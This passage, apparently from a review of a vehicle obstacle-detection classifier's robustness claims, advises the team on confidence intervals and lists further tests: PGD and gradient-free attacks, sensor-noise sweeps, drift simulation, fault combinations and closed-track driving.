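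The team must also add the units of ε and σ, which only it can supply. If the inputs are independent, the confidence interval for the 95% figure is 94.6% to 95.4%.

Some of the missing evidence may already be in the team's files. It can count missed obstacles separately from false alarms, and check which inputs the classifier got right both before and after the FGSM step. This could lower the 91%. After that, it still needs to:

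1. Run PGD and a gradient-free attack, and show that both can find planted failures.
2. Measure the real sensor noise and plot missed obstacles against σ, with many draws per input.
3. Simulate drift over whole drives, using errors estimated from the vehicle's own logs.
4. Test other single faults, then the combinations that a common cause could produce.
5. Drive the complete vehicle, in simulation or on a closed track, through faults that begin and end during the run. This is the first test on the list that could justify the word "resilient".
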